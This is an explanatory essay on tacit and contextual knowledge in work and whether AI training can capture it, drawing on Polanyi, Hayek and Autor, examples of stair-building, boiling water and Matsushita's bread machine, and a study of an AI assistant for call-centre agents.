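# Tacit and contextual knowledge in work, and whether AI training can capture it

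## What tacit and contextual knowledge are, and the argument about AI

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses in doing something but cannot fully put into words, such as how to keep a bicycle upright. Codified knowledge is knowledge written down in a form that others can use, such as a manual, a rule or a computer program. Contextual knowledge is knowledge of one setting, such as a firm, a building site, a customer or a machine. It may be tacit, or it may be something that any worker there could put into words but that no one has recorded. Philosophers and economists have discussed such knowledge since at least the 1940s. AI systems learn mostly from records and simulated exercises, so some writers conclude that they will miss much of what workers know, or will have to learn it separately for each line of work.

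A clerk who pays a firm's suppliers follows a manual that requires a second signature on any invoice above a certain sum. That rule is codified knowledge. She also knows that one supplier sends every invoice twice, the second time under a new number, so the accounting software misses the duplicate, and that the finance director, who has to sign the large invoices, is out until three this afternoon. Both facts are contextual knowledge, and she could explain either in a sentence. Now and then an invoice looks wrong to her and she sets it aside. She is usually right, though she could not tell a trainee what she saw. That knowledge is tacit, and it is also contextual to the extent that it rests on years of dealing with these particular suppliers.

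### Why details go unrecorded

The manual lacks these three things for different reasons. The clerk cannot explain what makes an invoice look wrong. Nobody has bothered to write down the supplier's habit of billing twice. The director's whereabouts change too often for a written note to stay accurate.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the standard statement of tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "We can know more than we can tell." He had explained the mechanism in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), using the example of a cyclist who attends to the ride as a whole while relying on many small muscular acts. She is aware of those acts only through what they contribute to the ride, and if she turned her whole attention to them she could no longer ride. Polanyi thought judgement works the same way. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook,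 but the list is useless until she has learned to apply it at the bedside. He also cited experiments in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but when questioned they named the wrong ones.

Knowledge also goes unwritten, perhaps more often, because recording it isn't worth the effort. More exact instructions take more effort both to write and to follow. Pedro Serôdio, in *Is AI the new breadwinner?*, distinguishes this kind of knowledge from knowledge that can't be written down at all. He believes that a large share of valuable work depends on the second kind, and he gives the example of chip factories. When a manufacturer moves a process to a new plant with identical equipment and written procedures, the share of usable chips can fall short by tens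 of percentage points while production starts up. Serôdio attributes the gap to experienced engineers' ability to recognize patterns of defects. The example is good evidence that written procedures leave something out, but weaker evidence that the missing part can't be written down, since some of the shortfall could come from quirks of the new building that nobody has yet noticed or recorded.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued against central economic planning. He pointed to knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as that of the shipper who earns his living by filling half-empty steamers, the estate agent who knows of temporary opportunities, and the manager who knows that a machine stands idle. Almost all of this knowledge is easy to put into words, but it goes out of date quickly and is spread among many people.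 Hayek added that an office compiling statistics has to lump together items that differ in location, quality and other particulars, even though a given decision may depend on those differences. He concluded that the planner must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot". His point about statistics also applies to records well outside economic planning.

### Whether tacit knowledge could be codified after all

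The economist Michael Piore, in *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work*, calls it a puzzle whether anyone could codify tacit knowledge, and asks whether science could understand it even if someone did. He leaves both questions open. His own view comes from watching factories install new equipment. Engineers or the vendor's staff got the equipment running on the spot, in effect as its first operators, rather than having the plant follow a blueprint that came with the machines, as he had expected. They gradually handed it over to workers with less schooling, who came to understand the job in their own way. These workers had great trouble explaining their understanding, and often altered the equipment to suit it. So this knowledge did not exist in any form until the work had begun.

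Polanyi conceded that motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, and that this helps in training. In some of the shock experiments, subjects who worked out which signals mattered could then avoid the shock deliberately. Some tacit knowledge is therefore tacit only until somebody investigates it. But Polanyi held that motion studies are always incomplete, because a teacher's instructions can't fully convey the knack of combining the movements. A learner who has mastered each movement must still discover that knack herself.

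Piore compares tacit knowledge to a language. Linguists can write a grammar and a dictionary, but native speakers do not usually learn the language from them, and it soon develops beyond what they describe.

### Autor's obstacle and the way round it

A conventional computer program cannot use knowledge that nobody can state, because a programmer has to spell out every step. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, the labour economist David Autor (2014) used the term "Polanyi's paradox" for the difficulty of automating tasks that people can do but cannot explain, such as cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl, identifying a bird from a glimpse or writing a persuasive paragraph. The paradox was his explanation for why computers had taken over bookkeeping and clerical routines but had not replaced most managers or cleaners.

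He saw two ways engineers dealt with the problem. One was to simplify the setting so that the unstated skill was no longer needed. He wrote that Google's self-driving car of that time compared its sensor data with painstakingly hand-made maps of roads, signals and signs, and called for its human operator when the road differed from the map. Engineers had written down the context for each road in advance.

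The alternative was machine learning, which Autor illustrated with the task of recognising a chair. A rule that a chair must have legs, arms, a seat and a back excludes the many chairs that lack one of these, but a looser rule lets in tables. A learning system instead uses a large collection of labelled pictures to work out statistically which features make the label "chair" more likely, and it can then label chairs that were not in the collection. Something like tacit knowledge has passed from people to a machine without anyone defining a chair. Autor noted the irony that the trained system cannot provide its programmers with an explanation of its decisions either.

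This weakens the original obstacle a good deal, though in 2014 Autor still called the challenges of automating judgement and common sense immense. He reported that researchers disagreed over how far learning from examples would go. Some expected it to match people, while others expected it to be right on average but miss the most important exceptions. Piore credits him with the view that machines will never fully replace the human capacity for tacit knowledge, which is stronger than what he says in these passages. By 2024 his emphasis had changed. Autor (2024) wrote in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* that AI is "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge", because it learns by example and gains abilities that nobody explicitly engineered. The older reading of the paradox still circulates. MIT SHASS's *Why AI can’t replicate the experienced executive’s gut instinct*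 (2026), a short notice from the university where Autor teaches, points readers to a Forbes article that cites his research for the claim that AI cannot mimic intuition.

Machines that learn from examples need examples to exist. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Jacob Schaal, 2025) therefore treats tacit knowledge and the abundance of data as separate factors in judging how open a task is to automation. Data can be abundant even when the knowledge is tacit. Nobody can say how they recognise a face, for example, but photographs of faces are plentiful. Data can also be missing for knowledge that is easy to state. The clerk could describe the double-billing supplier in ten words, but there may be no trace of it that a machine could learn from.

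### How a language model learns

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece. Its output depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has many billions of them. In the first stage of training, developers have the model predict the next word or word fragment at each point in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the words that actually followed more probable. To predict the next line of a complaint letter or a repair guide well, a model has to pick up regularities in how people complain or repair things, including many that no writer set out to explain.

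A language model becomes fluent from examples of use, much as Piore says native speakers do, without anyone programming the grammar into it. Evidently, a body of knowledge can resist reduction to rules and still be learned this way. But Piore also observes that a language keeps changing, and that still applies to a model whose training has ended.

Later in training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a procedure adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that score well. For a programming problem, the score may come from automatic tests. A simulated setting with tasks and an automatic grader is called a training environment. Through trial and error, a model can find methods that no text describes, but it can learn only from what the simulation includes. In a simulated accounts office, for example, a model can learn to watch for double billing only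 if the designers put it in or copied data that contained it.

After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. The model can still take into account whatever is in its context window, which is the text and other input available to it at one time, such as instructions, documents and the conversation so far. Adapting to that material without changing the weights is called in-context learning. If the clerk supplies three months of invoices and a note about the awkward supplier, the model may well catch the next duplicate. A new session starts without that information unless somebody has stored it and supplies it again.

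### The argument in four steps

The case for expecting AI systems to struggle with the particulars of work runs as follows.

1. Tasks in paid work depend on many local details.
2. Most of these details are unrecorded.
3. Training captures only what somebody has recorded or simulated.
4. What a model learns in one domain does not transfer to the next, where transfer means good performance in a setting or task that training did not include.

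The conclusion is that AI systems must learn context domain by domain, with new data or a new simulation for each.

Whether work depends on many local details is an empirical question, and the answer surely differs between jobs. Hayek argued from common experience that it does, remarking how much people have to learn in any occupation after their theoretical training. John Salvatier argues the same in an essay on the detail in ordinary tasks, using the example of building stairs. The answer depends on how many of the details change the result, since a worker may know a hundred things about an office and need only six of them to pay the bills correctly.

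Whether most details are unrecorded is also an empirical question, and the answer can change as firms start keeping new records. Emails and recorded calls already contain much that is in no manual. Better records would help more in some cases than in others. One note is enough to record that the supplier bills twice, but a record of the director's diary is useless by the evening. Capturing the clerk's ability to spot a bad invoice would take many examples of her decisions and how each turned out.

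The third step is partly true as a matter of logic, because training cannot put a fact into the weights if that fact neither appears in the training material nor follows from it. How much follows from the material is an empirical question, and on this point the step is worded too strongly. A model trained on thousands of accounts of bookkeeping trouble may check for duplicate invoices at a firm it knows nothing about, though it will not deduce that the firm's director is out until three.

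The usual way to measure such abilities is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. Serôdio argues that benchmarks test models under somewhat contrived conditions, and that real deployment is harder because real work also depends on tacit knowledge. He gives reasons for this but no measurement of how much harder deployment is. But whoever writes a test has to choose what goes in it, so it will leave out any detail that nobody has noticed.

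Most of the disagreement is about step 4, which is an entirely empirical question. In a 2014 footnote, Autor asked whether a machine that recognised chairs by reasoning about the human body would extend readily to bicycles or need a separate set of reasoning abilities. Particular facts do not carry over from firm to firm, since knowing one supplier's habits is no help with another firm's suppliers. A way of finding out such facts might carry over. In a 1952 passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 3803* (2022), Hayek said that a merchant's special knowledge cannot be "acquired once and for all", but he allowed that it might consist in a technique for finding out the circumstances "in a given field". An experienced bookkeeper brings such a technique to a new firm. She asks who signs, compares invoices with orders and looks up last year's disputes. If a model can take the same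 habits from firm to firm, step 4 fails where it matters most, even though each firm's facts are new to the model. But Hayek limited the technique to a given field, and a bookkeeper's may be of little use on a building site.

The third step concerns only training, so it would not apply to learning during use. A model can pick up a firm's particulars through its context window. It might also do so through continual learning, in which a model makes lasting improvements from experience after it has gone into use. Researchers are trying several methods for this. Either way, the system would still learn each workplace separately, as a new employee does. The conclusion would then be true but much less of an obstacle, because developers would not have to build a dataset or a simulation for every line of work. The system would need access to the invoices and to colleagues willing to answer its questions.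 It would also need feedback on how its decisions turned out, which is how the clerk learned to recognize a bad invoice.

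## Stairs, boiling water and bread: the detail in ordinary tasks

The claim that work depends on many local details is easiest to check on tasks small enough to follow from start to finish. John Salvatier, who spent much of his teens helping his father work on buildings the family owned, used two such tasks, building basement stairs and boiling water, in his 2017 essay *Reality has a surprising amount of detail*. He wanted to explain how people get stuck on a problem, even people who are the best in the world in their field, and was not writing about AI. The bread example comes from a long dispute among management scholars and sociologists over how much of a baker's skill engineers managed to build into a Japanese bread machine.

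### Building stairs

The design is simple. Two parallel boards, sixteen feet long, twelve inches wide and two inches thick, run from the basement to the floor above. Shorter boards lie across them as steps, each resting on a metal angle bracket at each end. The builder cuts the ends of the long boards at a slant, screws the boards into U-shaped brackets on the main floor, attaches the angle brackets and screws down the steps.

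The first cut is difficult because there is no obvious way to mark the right slant on the board. An angle that looks reasonable during sawing may not feel safe on the finished stairs. The cut also has to be very straight, so the saw needs a guide. Next the builder draws the lines for the steps, all at the same angle to the long board, and discovers that the board is not straight. Sawmills cut lumber while it is wet, and it warps as it dries. She goes back to the store for better boards, marks them, lines up the brackets and screws them on. The screws go in slightly askew and turn the brackets out of line. Guide holes would have prevented this, but she can't drill them in the same spots now because a screw follows the path of the old hole. She has to move the brackets an inch or so. She also has to avoid screws longer than two inches, which would come through the top of the step and could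 injure someone's foot.

Even this list leaves out the boards' actual thickness. North American sawmills plane a "two-inch" board down to about an inch and a half, so a two-inch screw is too long if the steps come from the same stock as the sides.

Salvatier argued with his father about the slanted cut while they were building stairs for the garage. He remembered from school that trigonometry gives the angle, and wanted to fetch his textbook. If the stairs rise a height h over a horizontal distance d, the board meets the floor at an angle of arctan(h/d). His father wanted to hold the board in place and trace the cut by marking where the floor and wall met it.

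Tracing is more accurate because the formula treats the board as a straight line. Suppose the middle of an evenly curved sixteen-foot board lies one inch off the line between its ends. Each end points just over one degree away from that line, so a cut at the calculated angle leaves a gap of a quarter of an inch or more at one side of the board. Tracing allows for the curve, and for a floor that isn't level.

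But tracing has its own difficulty, which Salvatier thought he had seen and his father had not. He leaves readers to work it out from a picture, but the problem is probably that an uncut board is too long to lie in its final position, so there is nothing to trace. Neither managed to explain his point to the other, and they stayed annoyed for three hours.

One reader commented under the essay that he had been stuck for a year on the same problem with a shed ramp. Another suggested standing a short, square-ended piece of board upright on the floor, against the long board, and drawing a line across the long board level with the top of the short piece. That line runs parallel to the floor, so it has the right slant, and the builder can copy it to the place where the cut should go. A second block held against the wall gives the vertical cut. The reader who suggested this teaches mathematics and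 said he had little or no carpentry experience. He described what he would do, not something he had tried. Still, he seems to have worked out a carpentry trick from general knowledge. This counts against a strict reading of step 3, because it suggests that some unrecorded details can be inferred from what people have recorded.

### Boiling water

Salvatier asks the reader to imagine studying heat in about 1800 with an unmarked thermometer. Small bubbles gather on the pot while the water is still cool enough to touch. They begin to rise, the pot hisses, larger bubbles follow, and the surface churns only later. It's hard to say which of these stages counts as boiling. He adds that water boils at a higher temperature in glass than in metal, and that in glass cleaned with sulphuric acid it gets hotter still and then boils in small explosions. A drop of water trapped between two other liquids,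 he writes, can reach at least 300°C without boiling.

*The Myth of the Boiling Point* (Chang, 2007) describes a thermometer from the 1750s that marks two boiling points, one at about 204°F, where water "begins to boyle", and one at 212°F, where it "boyles vehemently". Its maker was a professional who supplied scientific instruments to George III. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, had studied physics without ever hearing of such variations, so he repeated the old experiments in a chemistry laboratory. The temperature of the boiling water easily varied by 3°C from one vessel to another.

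The table lists results at normal atmospheric pressure from that essay and its companion pages, *Experiment 2*, *The superheating race* and *19th-century theories of boiling*. Superheating means heating a liquid past its normal boiling point without it boiling.

| Water and vessel | Experimenter | While boiling | Highest before boiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stainless steel pot | Chang | about 99°C | – |
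| Teflon-coated pot | Chang | at most 99°C | – |
| Glass with a coating of shellac | Marcet, 1842 | 99.7°C | – |
| Metal vessel | Gay-Lussac, 1810s | 100°C | – |
| Ordinary glass | Gay-Lussac, 1810s | 101.2°C | – |
| Glass treated with hot sulphuric acid | Marcet, 1842 | 103–104°C | over 105°C |
| Water after four weeks of shaking to remove air | De Luc, about 1770 | – | 112.2°C |
| Airless water in a special instrument | Donny, 1846 | – | 137°C |
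| Drops floating in other liquids | Dufour, 1861 | – | 178°C |
| Airless water, by an improved version of Donny's method | Krebs, 1869 | – | about 200°C (estimate) |

Salvatier's figure of 300°C is the exception. Dufour used the arrangement Salvatier describes and reached 178°C. In a modern version at the University of Twente, van Limbeek, Lhuissier and colleagues kept millimetre-sized drops of water in oil for several minutes at 170 to 190°C. Water may get hotter under other conditions, but these experiments do not support 300°C.

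The vessel matters because of how bubbles start. Vapour inside a bubble has to push against the pressure outside and also against surface tension, the mutual attraction of the water molecules around it, which tends to close the bubble up. In *Discussion point 3*, Chang explains that the extra pressure grows as the bubble gets smaller. As a formula, the bubble survives only if

vapour pressure ≥ outside pressure + 2σ/r,

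where σ is the surface tension and r is the radius of the bubble. Near 100°C, σ is about 0.059 newtons per metre. A bubble with a radius of a hundredth of a millimetre therefore needs water at about 103°C, and one with a radius of a thousandth of a millimetre needs a little over 120°C. A bubble starting from nothing would need infinite pressure.

In practice, bubbles grow from tiny pockets of air or empty space already held in the pores and scratches of a water-repellent surface. These pockets give a bubble a finite size to start from. This is why bubbles form readily on Teflon, and why a scratched beaker boiled at a lower temperature than a smooth one in Chang's laboratory. A drop floating in oil touches no solid surface, so it has no such pockets. Chang says he cannot fully account for the role of dissolved air, or for boiling below 100°C.

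Early researchers noticed that the vessel affected water's boiling temperature long before they knew why. Gay-Lussac thought that water boiled at a higher temperature in glass because it stuck to the glass. Marcet reasoned that water would boil below 100°C in a vessel coated with something it stuck to even less than metal, and his experiment confirmed it. Dufour then pointed out that drops touching no solid superheat far more than water in any glass vessel, so sticking could hardly be the main cause, even though that explanation had led Marcet to a correct prediction.

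*If the boiling point is indefinite, how can thermometers be made?* gives several reasons why people could make reliable thermometers despite this variation. Water reaches the extreme temperatures only before it boils, and it cools once steady boiling begins. Ordinary carelessness also helped, because dirty vessels, undissolved impurities and air left in the water all make boiling easier. A committee that the Royal Society appointed in 1776 found it more dependable to hang the thermometer in the steam instead of dipping it in the water. The temperature of saturated steam depends only on pressure, however the steam was produced, so an instrument maker who followed this advice could ignore the vessel, the air and the dust. The engineers who mapped roads in advance for Google's self-driving car did something similar.

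Few people notice any of this at home because nearly everyone boils water the same way, in a wide pot over strong heat. *Discussion point 2* mentions microwave ovens as an exception. They heat water evenly, without a hot surface, and the water may boil over violently when someone drops instant coffee into it. Even a large number of records of ordinary cooking would not show the effect of the vessel, because nearly all of them would describe the same method.

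Yet De Luc, Gay-Lussac and Marcet had published these details. Physics courses later dropped them, while engineers went on studying boiling for their own purposes. Chang learned of them from historical sources after years among scientists who had never mentioned them. So step 2 fails here, because the old papers contained more than most working physicists could have told an interviewer. A language model trained on such papers might be able to describe superheating, though its training data would also contain many more statements that water boils at 100°C.

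### Why experts and test designers leave details out

Salvatier argues that important details are invisible to people who haven't yet noticed them. They don't know what to look for, so the task just seems messy. For example, early thermometer makers used alcohol and even considered it as a standard fluid. De Luc needed careful work to show that alcohol expands unevenly as it warms, and that its expansion also depends on its concentration.

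Salvatier says that once someone has noticed a detail, it soon becomes transparent, so much a part of how she sees the task that she no longer thinks of it as something she had to learn. He asks readers to recall the insights that let them ride a bicycle or drive. Polanyi's cyclist cannot attend to her small movements while she rides, but Salvatier's claim also covers knowledge that people could easily state if they remembered that it needed stating.

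This makes experts poor at describing their own work. An experienced builder may tell a beginner to cut the boards, fix the brackets and screw on the steps. He leaves out the guide holes, though he could explain them in one sentence, because he drills them without thinking. Someone who learned the job recently may give a fuller account, having just made the mistakes. In *A Tacit Understanding*, Wood, Rust and Horne worked with expert learners and novices as well as master craftsmen to build an online resource for teaching craft skills. Recordings can also help, and researchers have studied bricklayers on video, but a recording doesn't show which of a worker's actions mattered.

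A test designer who has never built stairs won't know that boards warp. One who has built dozens may assume straight boards without thinking about it, or write a question that gives the rise and the distance and asks for the angle. A model could answer that question correctly and still be unable to fit a board in a real basement. Benchmarks of professional work have similar omissions. Omissions can also make a test harder than the job, because a real builder can go back to the store for another board or hold one up to see whether it fits, and a written question may allow neither.

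Salvatier supports all this with stories, mostly his own. They make it plausible that people overlook details in this way, but they cannot show how often it happens or how much harm it does.

### Matsushita's bread machine

In the 1980s, engineers at Matsushita Electric Industrial (now Panasonic) were developing a home bread machine, but their prototypes made poor bread. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer on the project, went to train with the head baker of the Osaka International Hotel. He could not tell the team what they needed to know, but while working beside him she noticed that he twisted the dough as well as stretching it. The team designed a kneading mechanism that did the same, and the machine sold very well after they solved several other problems.

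Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi made the episode famous in their 1995 book on how Japanese companies innovate. They argued that organisations create knowledge by converting it from one form to another. They called it socialization when Tanaka picked up the baker's tacit knowledge by working with him, and externalization when people put such knowledge into words or designs. People could then combine it with other explicit knowledge, and eventually absorb the result until it became tacit again. On this view, engineers can extract tacit knowledge and build it into a product. Tsoukas objects in *Do we really understand tacit knowledge?* that Nonaka and Takeuchi misunderstood tacit knowledge by treating it as knowledge not yet converted into explicit form.

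The evidence for the twist is weaker than its fame suggests. A review in strategy+business, *"The Knowledge-Creating Company" by Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi*, says several engineers apprenticed themselves to a baker because the dough had the wrong texture. Gourlay, in *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, notes that Nonaka and Takeuchi give both the bread's taste and the kneading as the problem. He argues that taste depends on the ingredients, how the dough matures and the baking, but not on kneading. Copying the baker's movement may well have helped if the problem was kneading, but if it was taste, one of the many other changes during development probably solved it. He adds that even scientists misjudge why their experiments succeed, so it would be common for a team to credit the wrong cause. Testing the machine with and without the twist would have settled the matter, but none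 of these accounts mentions such a test.

Harry Collins, a sociologist who has long studied tacit knowledge, asked instead how much of the baker's skill had ended up in the machine. In *The bread-making machine*, Collins and Ribeiro (2007) made bread with and without a machine and compared the actions each method required. They concluded that the machine reproduces the mechanical part of only a few of the actions in bread-making. Its users supply the rest, while a master baker working by hand needs no such help. They call the machine a "social prosthesis" because, like an artificial limb, it works as part of a larger whole that makes up for what it lacks.

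Somebody, perhaps the user, has to buy suitable flour, measure it, notice that the yeast is stale, clean the pan and decide whether the loaf is good enough. The flour comes from mills that keep its quality steady. Families must also accept a loaf in the shape of the pan.

Nonaka and Takeuchi could be right about the twist even if Collins and Ribeiro are right that it was a small part of the skill. The difference between the twist and the whole skill hardly matters to a family that wants fresh bread at breakfast, but it would matter to a hotel that planned to dismiss its baker because the machine makes good bread in people's homes.

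### Actions that a machine can copy

Collins and Ribeiro relied on a distinction that Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch drew in 1998 between two kinds of action. One kind is mimeomorphic action, which a person wants to perform the same way every time, almost as a machine would. Anyone or anything that reproduces the movement has reproduced the action. DevelopSense, a software-testing consultancy, illustrates this with Collins and Kusch's example of a golf swing, in which the player tries to eliminate variation.

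Polimorphic actions, such as apologising to a customer, have to vary with the social setting. Words that sound sincere the first time may sound insulting the third, and a joke that helps with one customer will offend another, so copying last week's successful apology exactly could be a mistake. In the accounts office, typing in an invoice number is mimeomorphic, and persuading a busy finance director to sign before lunch is polimorphic.

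Most jobs contain both. Gourlay notes that British bakeries in the 1940s commonly kneaded large batches by machine, while much of the rest of the work remained a craft. Firms often rearrange work so that more of it is mimeomorphic, which critics call deskilling. He believes Matsushita's engineers did this too, by designing a new way of making bread that a machine could carry out rather than transferring the baker's knowledge into a machine. He compares this with flight, which people achieved only after they stopped trying to imitate birds and changed the problem.

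The distinction explains the limits of a bread machine well, because the machine runs a fixed program, but it fits a language model less well. A language model can word an apology differently for each customer, and its training includes many apologies from different settings, so an action is not beyond it merely because the right behaviour varies. Keeping up with a changing setting is harder. An office's customs may shift after training has ended, and some are unique to that office. To follow them, the model would need current information in its context window or some form of continual learning.

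DevelopSense also describes what Collins calls repair, in which people fix small failures in their dealings with each other and with machines. Repair makes such an AI system harder to judge. A colleague who receives a slightly wrong message from the system will often guess the correct version and carry on, so part of the skill behind the finished work comes from the person, as it did with the bread.

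### Whether detail puts a task beyond machines

A task can have many details without being hard for a machine to learn. Chairs differ in more small ways than anyone could list, yet learning systems recognise them from labelled pictures. The people in Salvatier's stories learned the details by encountering them. It matters more whether the learner ever encounters a detail and can see its consequences.

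A crooked bracket is visible within seconds, and a robot with a camera could learn from one if its designers let it build things and see the results. A builder gets feedback on the slope of the stairs only when somebody walks down them. A model trained on text alone can learn the stair problems that people have described, including most of Salvatier's, since his essay lists them in order. Those descriptions would not teach it how a drill feels as it starts to slip.

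The stairs also support the four-step argument less than they first seem to. Guide holes, saw guides and screws of the right length matter in any basement, so a carpenter needs to learn about them only once. The curve of a particular board and the slope of a particular floor are local, and even an experienced carpenter has to check them each time. She can reuse the habit of checking, and a method such as tracing that works whatever she finds. Salvatier shows that an apparently simple task contains many consequential details, but most of his examples would also apply to the next staircase.

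### Detail from short rules

The technology writer Venkatesh Rao raised an objection in *Does Reality Have a Surprising Lack of Detail?* in early 2024, the week OpenAI announced its video generator Sora. He describes a video of a stormy sea beside a rocky coast. It looks richly detailed, but code short enough to fit in a 280-character tweet produced it. He grants that the code calls on a library of other code. Even so, the video may contain far less information than it seems to, and the same could be true of much of the world.

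A reader who commented on Salvatier's essay gave a purer example, the Mandelbrot set. Each point in the plane represents a complex number c, which has two parts. Starting from zero, one repeatedly squares the result and adds c, and the point belongs to the set if the results never grow without limit. This rule alone defines the set, yet anyone who magnifies the set's edge keeps finding new shapes. The reader took this as a sign that nobody can know everything. Rao suggested in his video that there might be less to know, but he too answers the question in his title with "No, but it's kinda complicated."

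If short rules explain much of the detail in work, broad training is more likely to capture it. A system that learned a rule could apply it to new cases without having seen each one. For example, wood warps because it shrinks unevenly as it dries, whether it is used for fences or stairs. But a builder who knows this still has to check which way a particular board has bent. Rao's code has the same limitation. It draws a convincing sea, but a pilot needs to know what the sea is like outside a particular harbour this morning. The code also only has to make the sea look right, while a boat builder would want the forces to be right as well.

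Only some of the detail in boiling follows a simple rule. The pressure of saturated steam follows a smooth curve that depends only on temperature, which gave thermometer makers a reliable fixed point. No comparably simple rule predicts how quickly heat passes from a hot surface into boiling water. According to Thermopedia, an engineering encyclopedia, formulas fitted to experiments still have large margins of error after many years of research, because the result depends on how water wets the surface and on the surface's shape at the scale of a micrometre. Models based on the physical mechanism do no better, and often worse, so engineers still need measurements.

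How much these details matter depends on what someone is trying to do. A colleague of Chang's suggested that viewers of *Experiment 2*, who might disagree over whether a pot was really boiling, be asked whether they would put the pasta in. A cook can ignore a difference between 99°C and 101°C that would make a thermometer scale inaccurate. Superheating is a curiosity in a physics lesson, but it seriously worried people who ran steam boilers in the nineteenth century because it could cause explosions. On the stairs, a thin piece of wood may be enough to fill a quarter-inch gap beneath a board, but a screw that is a quarter of an inch too long can injure someone.

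Salvatier believes people attempting something new cannot tell in advance which details will be crucial. He concedes that for fairly simple things people have done for a long time, it is often enough to deal with the details as they come up. Much paid work is of this kind. But this approach works only if the worker is present when a problem appears and able to notice it, and a model given only a written description of the job may not be.

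## Call-centre agents: learning from records of skilled work

Nobody had a record of what the hotel's head baker did, so Matsushita sent a software developer to work beside him. A support centre that serves customers by text chat, however, stores every word its staff type, how long each chat took and whether the agent solved the problem. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied what happened when one firm gave its support agents an AI assistant trained on such chats.

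### The firm and its assistant

The firm, which the authors do not name, is one of the 500 largest companies in the United States and sells software to small and medium-sized businesses. Most of its agents worked in the Philippines and answered American business owners' questions about matters such as payroll, taxes and passwords. A chat lasted about 40 minutes on average, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong. The best agents in this line of work tend to ask more questions before offering a solution, which takes a few more minutes but keeps them from solving the wrong problem. Managers coached each agent once a week, but they had time to review only a few chats and often told agents to finish chats faster without explaining how.

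A separate company built the assistant on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model now several generations old. Its developers trained the model further on past chats labelled with their outcomes, such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how quickly. They gave more weight to chats by top performers. Further training favoured replies that showed empathy, gave suitable technical documentation and avoided unprofessional language. The model had to learn when to ask another question or how to calm an angry customer from the differences between chats that went well and those that went badly, because nobody wrote rules for these things.

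During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and showed the agent links to the firm's internal documents. Agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions, and on average they followed 38 per cent of them. The assistant offered nothing on topics where it had too little training data.

### Who gained

The firm tried the assistant on a small group in August 2020 and introduced it more widely over the following autumn and winter. Every agent first had to attend a three-hour session with one of only two trainers, so members of the same team got access months apart. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had data on 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 used the assistant during the period. They estimated its effect with the equation

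y_it = α_i + δ_t + β·AI_it + γ·X_it + ε_it

where y_it is the number of problems that agent i resolves per hour in month t. The term α_i is a constant for each agent, δ_t captures whatever affects everyone in a given month, such as tax season, X_it is the agent's length of service, and ε_it is the remaining error. AI_it is 1 once the agent has the assistant and 0 before. So β measures how much an agent's output changed when she got access, compared with agents who did not have it at the time.

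Agents solved an estimated 0.30 more problems per hour, up 15 per cent from 1.97. Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave a figure of nearly 14 per cent in their 2023 working paper, which is still quoted. The gain was almost entirely in speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter and agents handled more of them at once, while the share of problems solved and customers' ratings of the agents barely changed.

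The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36 per cent more problems per hour, and agents in their first month also gained a great deal. Neither the most skilled fifth nor agents with more than a year's service had a significant increase. The top agents solved a slightly smaller share of problems and received slightly lower ratings. The authors propose that the system's suggestions distracted them, or tempted them to accept an adequate reply when they would otherwise have written a better one. A system that mainly passed on the best agents' methods would produce roughly this pattern, since those agents had nothing to learn from it.

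### Evidence that skilled habits spread

New agents resolved about 1.8 problems per hour at first. Without the assistant, they took eight to ten months to reach 2.5 per hour. Agents who had it from their first day reached that rate in two months and passed 3 per hour after five months. Another group received it in their fifth month, and their output then began to rise faster.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared what agents wrote, using software that scores two texts from 0 to 1 by how close they are in meaning. Chats by high-skill and low-skill agents scored 0.55 against each other when neither group had the assistant, and 0.61 when both did. For comparison, even a skilled agent's own chats from before and after she got the assistant scored only 0.67 against each other. Most of the rise came from changes in how the less skilled agents wrote. The researchers call this evidence only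 suggestive, because an agent's words also depend on what her customers ask.

Outages offer better evidence that agents learned from the assistant. It sometimes stopped working for minutes or hours, once because an engineer crashed it with a load test. During these outages, agents who had been using it still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. The gain was slight after one month of use and clear after three, so they had apparently learned something they could use unaided. But the gain appeared only among agents who had followed many of the assistant's suggestions in their first month, and those agents may have been keener to learn. Outages were also rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and the data for these chats cover only speed, not whether the agent solved the problem.

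### What the study cannot separate

The assistant was trained on chats by the firm's best agents, but it also had GPT-3's general command of English, extra training in empathy and a quick way to find the right document. Any of these could have helped a beginner. No group of agents used a version trained without those chats, so nobody can say how much of the 15 per cent gain came from them.

Some results suggest that the benefit did not come only from the firm's own chats. Agents' English became more idiomatic, especially in the Philippines, and GPT-3 could have supplied that without training on those chats. The time saved was greatest on moderately rare topics, where chats became 14 per cent shorter, compared with about 10 per cent for the most common ones. The researchers think links to documents may have been particularly valuable there. In those cases the assistant was retrieving codified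 knowledge that a beginner would otherwise have had to search for. General training may also explain some of the spread of good habits, since one phrase the assistant had learned to favour was "Happy to help you get this fixed asap", which a model hardly needs top performers' chats to learn. If general training supplied much of the benefit, the result is weaker evidence that AI can capture a firm's tacit knowledge, but it also weakens the claim that an AI system must learn each workplace from scratch.

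Managers chose who received the assistant first, and they may have favoured stronger agents. To check this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues replaced each agent's own access date with the date her team first got access, and the estimated gain grew. The pilot had assigned agents at random, but the researchers had no data on its control group and had to compare the pilot users with everyone else. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a randomised experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where support agents could also change or disregard the assistant's suggestions. Agents with the assistant identified problems sooner, finished chats faster and got better ratings. This makes it more likely that such assistants help, but it does not show where the useful knowledge comes from.

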